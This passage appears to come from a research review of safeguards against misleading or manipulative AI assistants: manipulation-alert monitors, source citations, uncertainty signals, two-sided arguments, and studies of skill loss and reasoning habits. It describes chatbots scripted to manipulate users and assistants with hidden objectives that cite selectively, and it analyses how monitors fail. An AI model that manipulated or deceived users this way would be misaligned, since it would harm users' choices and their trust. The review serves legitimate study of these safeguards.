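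DISARM reduced belief shift by 78%, while AI Watchdog reduced compliance by 25% (18 divided by 71.7). Measured in standard deviations, AI Watchdog's effect is larger, at about 0.95 compared with 0.50 for DISARM. Neither comparison shows which tool is better. Zero is a natural target for belief shift because it means the agent didn't move people at all, but zero compliance would mean rejecting every suggestion, including those people would have accepted from anyone. A percentage reduction may therefore understate AI Watchdog's effect. With only 30 people per arm, its effect in standard deviations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5.

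DISARM gives the more precise estimate, but AI Watchdog tests detection more realistically. Awareness changed only in the DISARM study, where users rated the advice as more biased than the control group did (5.55 versus 4.30 out of 7) and trusted the agent's intentions less. This may be because DISARM's alerts included explanations for their accusations while AI Watchdog's only raised a question, but the two studies also differed in their tasks, chatbots and measures. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of alert to people doing the same task, with some labels taken from the agent's plan and others from a fallible classifier.

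### Changing the answer itself

Developers can also build safeguards into an assistant's answers, so that no separate monitor is needed. They might have the assistant cite sources, admit uncertainty or mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. These changes protect users better against honest mistakes than against hidden objectives, because an assistant with a hidden objective can choose sources selectively and express confidence wherever doing so serves that objective.

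Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources on factual questions. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that sources and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without either increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and led people to rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that explanations help only if they make answers easy to check. A reader can open a link without knowing the subject, but a fluent explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

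A citation protects only the people who check it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models can seem authoritative by imitating experts' citations, structured answers and confident tone. The lawyers who filed invented cases had citations they could have checked. A trial of source links should therefore record whether people open them, and include some links that don't support the claim.

Admitting uncertainty has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the assistant is less certain when it is wrong. An assistant that hedges every answer gives the user no more guidance than a general disclaimer. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure", with impersonal wording in answers from a medical search engine. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this among several studies showing that signs of uncertainty affect overreliance, but add that language models still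 can't express their uncertainty reliably and tend to sound confident by default. Blanchard and colleagues cite more encouraging work in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how often the model was right.

An assistant can also build a form of forcing into its reply by withholding part of the answer so that the user has to finish the reasoning. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this with partial solutions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in that study, partial solutions reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. Seeing all the steps may have made errors easier to find, in which case the benefit did not come from making users do more work.

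A "Sponsored" label gives users a reason to doubt a recommendation but no way to check it. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, labels combined with a warning did not significantly reduce how often participants chose sponsored books. Fewer than one in four participants in that research noticed that the chatbot was steering them. Noticing may not be enough, since in an older experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024), even people who correctly identified the steering often chose the promoted product.

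The hotel choice in the AI Watchdog study may have gone better than the novel choice because participants could compare hotel ratings and prices through Google links, while an unread novel is harder to judge. But the control group had the same links and half of them still chose the worse hotel, so easy checks may not help unless something also prompts people to make them. This explanation is speculative because the researchers did not report who opened the links.

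### Arguments for both sides

A user who sees only one answer may look for reasons to believe it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Showing the best argument for each possible answer might counteract this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 192 people and GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those now in use.

Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. Half of them then read the model's argument for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

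People who had read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 75%. The arguments did make people follow the model less closely. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose about threefold during the conversation, compared with about fivefold in the group that hadn't read the arguments.

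People who read both arguments were also right more often on questions where the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy on questions where it was right. A good safeguard should produce this pattern, but the comparison was exploratory, not specified in advance, and used one question per person.

However, the group with both arguments did worse on a standard score for the accuracy of stated probabilities. The model was right three times in four, so people who confidently deferred to it usually scored well. A safeguard that increases doubt does more harm when the assistant is more reliable, as with the warning in the earlier worked example.

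Recchia and colleagues also examined the 72 conversations, out of 192, in which a person got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. This supports the idea that visible inconsistencies help users, but the protection is fragile. A better model may contradict itself less often while still being wrong, and a competent deceiver would avoid contradictions.

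### When checking makes people surer of a mistake

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read a GPT-4 answer with its reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

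The lists did not help. People who had them got 73% of the answers right, and people without them got 74%. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). For the second wave, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed the instructions, and they found no significant difference. The quality of the lists may partly explain the results, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

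More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A wrong answer often contains many true statements, so a search that starts from them will find plenty of support.

Another possibility is that GPT-4 and the web misled people in the same direction on hard questions. Researchers could test this by comparing how these participants did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong with how people did who researched the same questions without seeing its answer. Ten people worked without any AI help and got 73% right overall, about the same as the main groups. Ten is too few for a firm conclusion, especially as their individual scores ranged from 50% to nearly 90%.

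Everyone in the main groups estimated the answer before seeing GPT-4's, a step that resembles cognitive forcing. It can't have done much to protect people who knew nothing about Lojban grammar or surgery, because people who are only guessing have little reason to resist a detailed argument. Asking users to answer first probably works better when they know something about the subject.

### The costs of interrupting

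Checking can take a long time. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, 20 minutes on each of 48 questions came to about 16 hours per person. The participants' accuracy was still slightly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer from GPT-4. That effort might be worthwhile for a medical decision, but few people would make it for a restaurant recommendation.

Safeguards can also annoy users. Smith and colleagues first tried a version of DISARM with a permanent panel that listed every tactic and incentive. The 12 people who tested it rarely used the panel, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. The testers also thought that repeated warnings could become a burden, and the first warning sometimes appeared before they had finished reading the message it was about. The team therefore kept a single compulsory notice, delayed it, and made further details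 optional. Earlier computer security research by Jenkins and colleagues (2016) supports the delay. They found that people ignore a warning far less often when it appears at a quieter moment than when it interrupts a task.

False alarms are a more serious problem. The classifier behind AI Watchdog agreed with the script on 92% of replies when Poonsiriwong and colleagues selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. Each participant in the alert arms received about four alerts on replies the script treated as neutral. A few of these may have been justified, since the chatbot could manipulate without being instructed to, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of neutral replies. Nearly a third of the alerts participants saw were therefore probably mistaken.

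False alarms would make up a much larger share of alerts outside the experiment, where manipulation is presumably rarer. In the alert arms, the classifier caught about 88% of the scripted manipulation and raised an alert on about 22% of neutral replies. If one in 50 replies on an ordinary chatbot were manipulative (an invented rate), then in every 1,000 replies the classifier would catch about 18 of the 20 manipulative ones and raise about 216 false alarms, or 12 for every correct alert. Users would have good reason to ignore the alerts. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 22% to below 2% for false alarms not to outnumber correct alerts.

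A faulty monitor can also mislead users who trust it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2026) with a wearable fact-checker that nudged people while they listened to claims. The device improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones without a measurable increase in mental effort, but its errors steered people away from accurate information. A trial of an alert should therefore include deliberate false alarms on good advice and count how often people reject that advice.

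A monitor could also be used to manipulate people. AI Watchdog changed people's choices without measurably increasing their awareness of manipulation, so a company could use a similar tool to steer customers away from a competitor's assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the monitors as well as the chatbots. They also argue that a monitor should run on the user's device, because it has to read every message. In a survey they cite, 82% of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. In the experiment, however, the classifier ran on a computer controlled by the researchers.

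## What happens to people's own reasoning when the assistant is taken away?

The trials of AI Watchdog and DISARM ended soon after the conversation, so they show how people decided with a chatbot and an alert on the screen, but not how they would judge advice later with neither. Researchers study this with an unassisted test. They first measure what everyone can do without help. One group then uses an AI system for a while, and a comparison group works without it. Finally, both groups solve the same new problems without AI.

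*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for pupils to practise maths. A journal published the paper in 2025, but the study used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chat window. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

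During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the controls, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

Practice scores partly measure the assistant, because a pupil who copies a right answer gets full marks without learning anything. A school that looked only at these scores would have concluded that both tools helped a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning.

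### What a lower score can mean

People who practised with AI may do worse alone than people who practised without it for several reasons. They may have lost a skill through lack of use, or failed to gain one because the assistant did the work while the comparison group practised. They may still be able to solve the problems but no longer feel like trying, or they may just be tired.

Researchers need a pretest as hard as the final test to tell a lost skill from missed practice. Suppose both groups score 60% on the pretest. On the final test, the people who practised alone score 75% and the AI users score 65%. The AI users lost no skill, but they finished 10 points behind because they learned less.

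Adding a group that spends the practice period on something unrelated would help. If AI users did worse than this group, using AI did some harm beyond the missed practice. None of the experiments below included such a group, so none can fully separate that harm from the effect of missing practice.

Effort and fatigue are easier to check. Researchers can pay for correct answers, so that participants who give up earn less, and they can give the test after a rest or on another day.

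### Fifteen minutes of easy answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. (A different team ran the study that logged copying and pasting.)

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar was then removed, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and added a short pretest. In the third, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions, five with or without AI and then three alone.

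The table shows how people did on the three test problems, with the AI group before the slash and the control group after it. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
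| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more of them, although in the repeated fractions experiment that difference could easily be due to chance.

The first row is unreliable because of the people Liu and colleagues excluded. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed had failed all three test problems, the full groups would have had almost the same average, about 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group. The exclusions alone could therefore have produced the gap, although that assumption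 is extreme.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem by screening people on the pretest, before anyone had used AI. This excluded about 12% of each group. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions. In the reading experiment, which also screened people on a pretest, the gap was 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 22.

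Fatigue is unlikely to explain why AI users did worse, since the control group had worked harder, and people don't forget how to divide fractions in ten minutes. The remaining explanations are missed practice and loss of effort, and there are signs of both. The difference between the groups in problems skipped is about half the difference in problems solved, which suggests that some people gave up. But AI users also did worse on the problems they attempted, perhaps because they had practised less. One of the three fraction problems in the test was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which favoured people who had already worked it out for themselves.

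The instructions said that pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants could skip problems without losing money. People who skip a fraction problem in a low-paid online study might not skip one in an exam or on a mortgage application.

Participants also didn't know when they would lose the assistant, although the instructions had said it would be missing for some problems. Losing it may have annoyed them enough to reduce their effort. In the second and third experiments, the control group lost a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips at the same moment, so the screen changed in a similar way for both groups. But losing the sidebar is probably less frustrating than losing an assistant that supplies the answers.

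Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. This shift could appear within minutes and wear off as quickly. Each experiment covered only one occasion, so it can't show whether people formed a habit that carries over to the next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

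### Learning to program with an assistant

When participants are new to a subject, researchers can study the failure to gain a skill without having to rule out the loss of an old one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this in a trial for the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

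InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical person in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person in the AI group, so the control group had more practice fixing them. This gap matters for safeguards because people need the same skill to catch an assistant's mistakes. But the breakdown by type of question was exploratory, and Shen and Tamkin did not test whether running into more errors caused the control group's higher scores.

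The participants had little reason to learn. The researchers told them to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Someone who has to use Trio at work for the next year might study the code the chatbot writes more carefully.

People can secretly use AI in any unassisted test held online. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools. If people in a control group use AI during practice, the two groups become more alike, which may hide a real effect. Cheating on the test itself could raise either group's score, so its effect on the difference between them is hard to predict.

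Newer coding tools leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built games that met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users on questions about their own code.

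Everyone then added features to their game with only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the former agent users did worse than the others. This adjusted comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because the agent had affected the first version's quality. Someone who built an equally good game with the weaker tool was probably a better programmer, in ways that a 12-question background quiz may not have captured. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the limited chatbot affected understanding.

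Small samples seriously limit much of this research. Liu and colleagues describe earlier evidence as largely correlational or based on small samples. One of their examples is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint in which Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG to record brain activity while people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. The study received wide publicity for the idea that relying on AI builds up "cognitive debt". But only 54 people took part, and only 18 came to the last session, when people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. With 18 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues found effects on solving of 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations, which a study of that size would usually miss.

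### Four weeks of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested how well people tell real news from fake, a skill more relevant to cognitive security than maths or programming. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four headlines paired with images, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer using evidence from web searches, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

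Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items without it, straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper concludes that AI assistance may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

The results don't establish a lasting decline in people's own judgement. The clear drop appeared only in judgements that people made after up to nine rounds of conversation on each of four items, and Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue contributed to it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's AI use, is a better measure of what people had retained. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so accuracy may not have changed.

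It isn't clear that accuracy fell more after the conversations than before them. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 21 based on the published figures.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group judged the news without AI throughout. Such a group might also have got worse as the novelty wore off. Each phase had only two fake items, so a slightly harder set in week 4 would look like a loss of skill. The fall occurred almost entirely on fake items. People did not get better at recognising real news, which they should have if they had just become more trusting. So either they had become worse at telling real news from fake or the later fakes were harder.

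The chatbot was also more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers first tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. This probably inflated the 21-point gain. It also gave participants little chance to catch the chatbot making a mistake, and catching one might have made them more alert. The paper reports 4,536 ratings, but 67 people following the described procedure would produce about 2,400. The statistics for the main test fit the smaller number.

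The study better supports the more modest claim that three sessions with a persuasive fact-checker did not make people noticeably better at spotting fakes on their own. It gives developers no evidence that such a chatbot will also teach people to check the news.

### Hints or answers?

In these experiments, only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to an assistant that gave hints (GPT Tutor), one that gave answers (GPT Base) or no AI. Their experiment is the best evidence that the design of an assistant can protect what people learn. But GPT Tutor also had input from teachers, so the experiment can't show how much the hints and the teachers' input each contributed. Although pupils did far better in practice with GPT Tutor, they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

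Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested a simpler kind of partial help. In their experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, two of the three groups could ask for help. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the researchers paid participants for their points, so participants had a reason to think before asking and to keep trying in the test.

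After the help ended, accuracy did not differ detectably between the three groups. People who had received the cheaper hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the group without AI. They also improved less from the first phase to the last on a score combining speed and accuracy, but that difference was not statistically significant. Cheaper hints may therefore have made people slower without making them less accurate.

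The paper's abstract gives a stronger result, that people who asked for help did worse later. That comparison isn't randomised. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, and they may have been better at the puzzles to begin with. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working independently improved more, but that comparison isn't randomised either.

Liu and colleagues' data show how misleading such comparisons can be. After the second fractions experiment, they asked participants in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted direct answers solved 65% of the test problems, the 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%.

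But the control group, who also worked without AI, solved only 77%. Having a chatbot and ignoring it can hardly have made people 12 points better at fractions than having none, so the difference probably reflects who chose to ignore it. If stronger or more motivated people were more likely to ignore the chatbot, they may also have been more likely to ask for hints, so the 11-point advantage of hints over answers may have little to do with the hints. The three groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in skill.

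The same problem affects Shen and Tamkin's study, which sorted AI users into six patterns of use. People who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on the pattern. Those who left the coding or debugging to the chatbot averaged between 24% and 39%. Each pattern covered only two to seven people. The 12 people in the high-scoring patterns averaged about 69% overall, close to the control group's 67%. This makes it plausible that engaged users lose nothing, but the comparison is between the more engaged half of one group and everyone in the other.

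In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions were later better at spotting fakes on their own (a correlation of 0.29), but slightly worse while they still had the chatbot. This trade-off would be important if it held up. However, the study classified conversations by 21 strategies and this result only just reached significance (*p* = .047), so it may be due to chance.

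AI help doesn't always harm unassisted performance, and it can improve learning when the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, scores rose by 17% among people who received maths help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who received none. The risk to unassisted performance is greatest when an assistant gives complete answers on demand, and tutors that give hints have the best evidence of avoiding it. The randomised evidence for hints comes from maths and logic puzzles, so it is unknown whether the same holds for judging advice.

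### A trial that compares safeguards

To find out, researchers could have people judge financial or health claims that have known answers. Everyone would take a pretest, and chance would then assign them to one of six arms for a practice session:

| Arm | Practice session | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Judges claims without AI | What ordinary practice teaches |
| Unrelated task | Does something else | Whether AI use is worse than no practice |
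| Answers | An assistant gives a verdict with reasons | The effect that safeguards should reduce |
| Answers with alerts | The same assistant, with a monitor that marks doubtful replies | Whether alerts teach people to check or do the checking for them |
| Own answer first | The same assistant, after the user commits to an answer | Whether cognitive forcing keeps people in practice |
| Hints | An assistant asks questions and points to evidence but gives no verdict | Whether the tutoring result applies to judging advice |

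The assistant should be wrong on a fixed share of claims, say one in five, and on the same claims in every arm that uses it. In the hints arm, it would point participants to misleading evidence on those claims. Participants could then learn that checking is worthwhile, which they couldn't learn from the chatbots in most of these experiments, because those were almost never wrong.

The test should take place on another day, so that fatigue and the immediate contrast with easy answers can fade. In one half, people would judge new claims alone. In the other, they would receive both good and bad advice from an unfamiliar assistant with no safeguard, to test whether they can tell the two apart.

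Researchers could pay a random half of each arm for correct answers. If a gap between arms shrank when people were paid, differences in effort would explain at least part of it. Researchers would also need to tell everyone in advance about the test without help, so that it surprises no one. But the warning may prompt people to study the assistant's reasons more closely than they would in daily life, so the trial could underestimate the harm.

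Researchers should base any exclusions only on the pretest and analyse all remaining participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Screen recordings or a supervised room would deter participants from secretly using AI.

Six arms are expensive, and a team that could afford only four should probably keep the alone, answers, alerts and hints arms. It could still compare a safeguard that does the checking for people with one that makes them do it themselves. It could no longer separate missed practice from active harm, but a company choosing between an alert and a tutor doesn't need that distinction.

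## How can changes in reasoning habits be followed over months and years?

Reasoning habits are things people do unprompted, such as opening a source, trying a problem before asking the assistant, or asking for the case against their own view. An unassisted test doesn't measure these habits, because it only shows what people can do when given a problem. Someone who knows how to check a claim but rarely bothers would do well on the test and still accept a bad answer at home. That person needs a reminder or a better-designed assistant, whereas someone who checks every claim but does it badly needs teaching.

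Software can record some habits without asking people anything, but every record has gaps:

| Habit | Possible record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a source | Links opened and searches made soon after an answer | Checks on another device, or asking a friend |
| Trying first | A draft or an answer written before the first request | Thinking that leaves no trace |
| Asking for the other side | Messages that request counterarguments | People who already know the counterarguments |

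Tests of ability are harder to repeat because they can train people. Someone who judges planted false headlines every month will come to expect them. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to take the test only once, after either one month or six. This design requires more participants because researchers can't follow individuals and must compare group averages instead.

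### A month with a chatbot

In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial had nine arms, one for each combination of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

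Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk. The comparisons between text and voice are not fully randomised either, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text.

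For a larger trial, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary its behaviour in five steps, from colder and more formal to warmer and more inclined to seek a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

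At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People with a warm version were also 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and over the month this sadness grew faster than among people with a cold version. A single-session trial would have missed both changes.

Kirk and colleagues also measured "reliance" by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its advice or information that week. In the first week, reliance was 7.2 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy. In the fourth week, it was 10.1 points higher. This is a change in self-reported habit, but not necessarily for the worse, since the advice may have been good. Neither trial reports how well people reasoned.

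### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay people to give up a technology they already use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated it spent more time offline, reported greater well-being and were less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

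Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group was the control, and it gave up AI briefly instead of not at all because people who also give something up are less likely to guess what the researchers expect or to drop out. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

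The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by about 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group still reported using AI less than the control group did. But among the people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ detectably between the groups. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, so the records may have missed a real difference. Even so, a study of habits shouldn't rely on self-reports.

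Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning, but a later trial could add an unassisted reasoning test before and after the break. This would measure the effect of stopping AI use, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. If someone gradually stopped checking claims over two years, two weeks without a chatbot might not bring the habit back.

A study at the University of Calgary, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, comes closer to separating habit from ability. Over about two weeks, participants use chatbots normally, then have them blocked in a way they can bypass, then blocked completely, and then return to normal use. They also visit a laboratory five times for an hour or more of thinking tasks. How often people bypass the first block could indicate habit, and the laboratory tasks could measure ability. But if everyone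 goes through the phases in the same order, improvement from practising the tasks could be mistaken for an effect of losing the chatbot.

### When people don't do what they were assigned

Researchers can rarely make people use a tool or stay away from it for several months. They can instead encourage a randomly chosen group to use it, for example with a free subscription or reminders, and give the others no encouragement.

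Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the tool is a browser add-on that asks users for their own answer before showing the chatbot's. After six months, 50% of the encouraged group use it, compared with 10% of the other group, who found it on their own. In a test, 64% of the encouraged group and 60% of the other group check a doubtful claim, so the effect of the encouragement is 4 percentage points. The encouragement changed whether 40% of people used the add-on. The other 60% would have done the same either way, so the 40% must account for the whole difference. The effect on them is 4 / 0.40, or 10 percentage points.

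Economists call this figure the local average treatment effect. It applies only to people who used the add-on because of the encouragement, not to those who would have installed it anyway or those who refused it. The calculation assumes that the encouragement affected checking only through the add-on, and that it didn't put anyone off using the add-on. If the weekly reminders themselves made people more careful, the 10-point estimate would be too high.

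Partial compliance causes a similar error. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81% of those who finished in the two-week group had complied fully. Someone who sent a single message to ChatGPT counted as non-compliant, despite having given up AI for almost the whole period. Dividing the effect by 0.81 would treat such people as if they had never stopped, and would exaggerate the benefit of stopping.

*Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, a trial registered by researchers at the Paris School of Economics, uses a similar design. It assigns people from a representative French sample either to 28 days of daily personal conversations with an AI or to a comparison group. The trial is about loneliness and well-being, but researchers could use the same approach to study how people check advice.

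Another option is to give everyone access, but in random order. A school authority could introduce a hint-giving tutor in ten more of its 40 schools each term, and compare the schools that have it with those still waiting. The order has to be random because keen schools would otherwise go first. The comparison ends when the last schools get the tutor, so this study could measure the effects of at most three terms of use.

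### Ten years of maths problems

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers didn't arrange, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of that release in ALEKS, an online platform where school and college students practise maths. They analysed 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025. The team came from the University of California, Irvine, and McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

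A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on it. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared. Comparing the two changes removes the effects of anything that influenced both equally, such as a weaker year group or a faster website.

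Over the eleven quarters after the release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. Ten-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots, showed no detectable change. On a separate ALEKS test that places students in college courses, answers to word problems also became relatively faster (by 11.6%) when the test was unsupervised, but not when it was supervised. This difference is good evidence that students' habits changed, and that they had not simply become quicker at word problems.

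Rismanchian and colleagues studied ability using randomly selected placement-test questions, because the test's other questions are adapted to each student. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reported that students were "25% less likely" to answer correctly, which would be a larger fall. If 60% of answers had been right before, a 25% fall in the odds would leave about 53% right, while "25% less likely" would mean 45%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, or from just under 60% right to about 46% in this example.

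The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, the gap between the two types of problem would have continued as before. This is fairly convincing for practice times, because older students were already getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before the release, and the later fall in their relative times reversed that trend. The assumption has less support for supervised test results. Those data start in mid-2020, so they cover only about two years before ChatGPT, when the pandemic was disrupting schools, and the main estimate uses 6,698 answers to 66 questions.

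On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could raise unsupervised results while lowering supervised ones. This is convincing if both changes have the same cause, but they may have different causes. Students who copy answers from a chatbot would raise the unsupervised results even if no one had learned less, and something else, such as schools spending less time on word problems, could have lowered the supervised ones.

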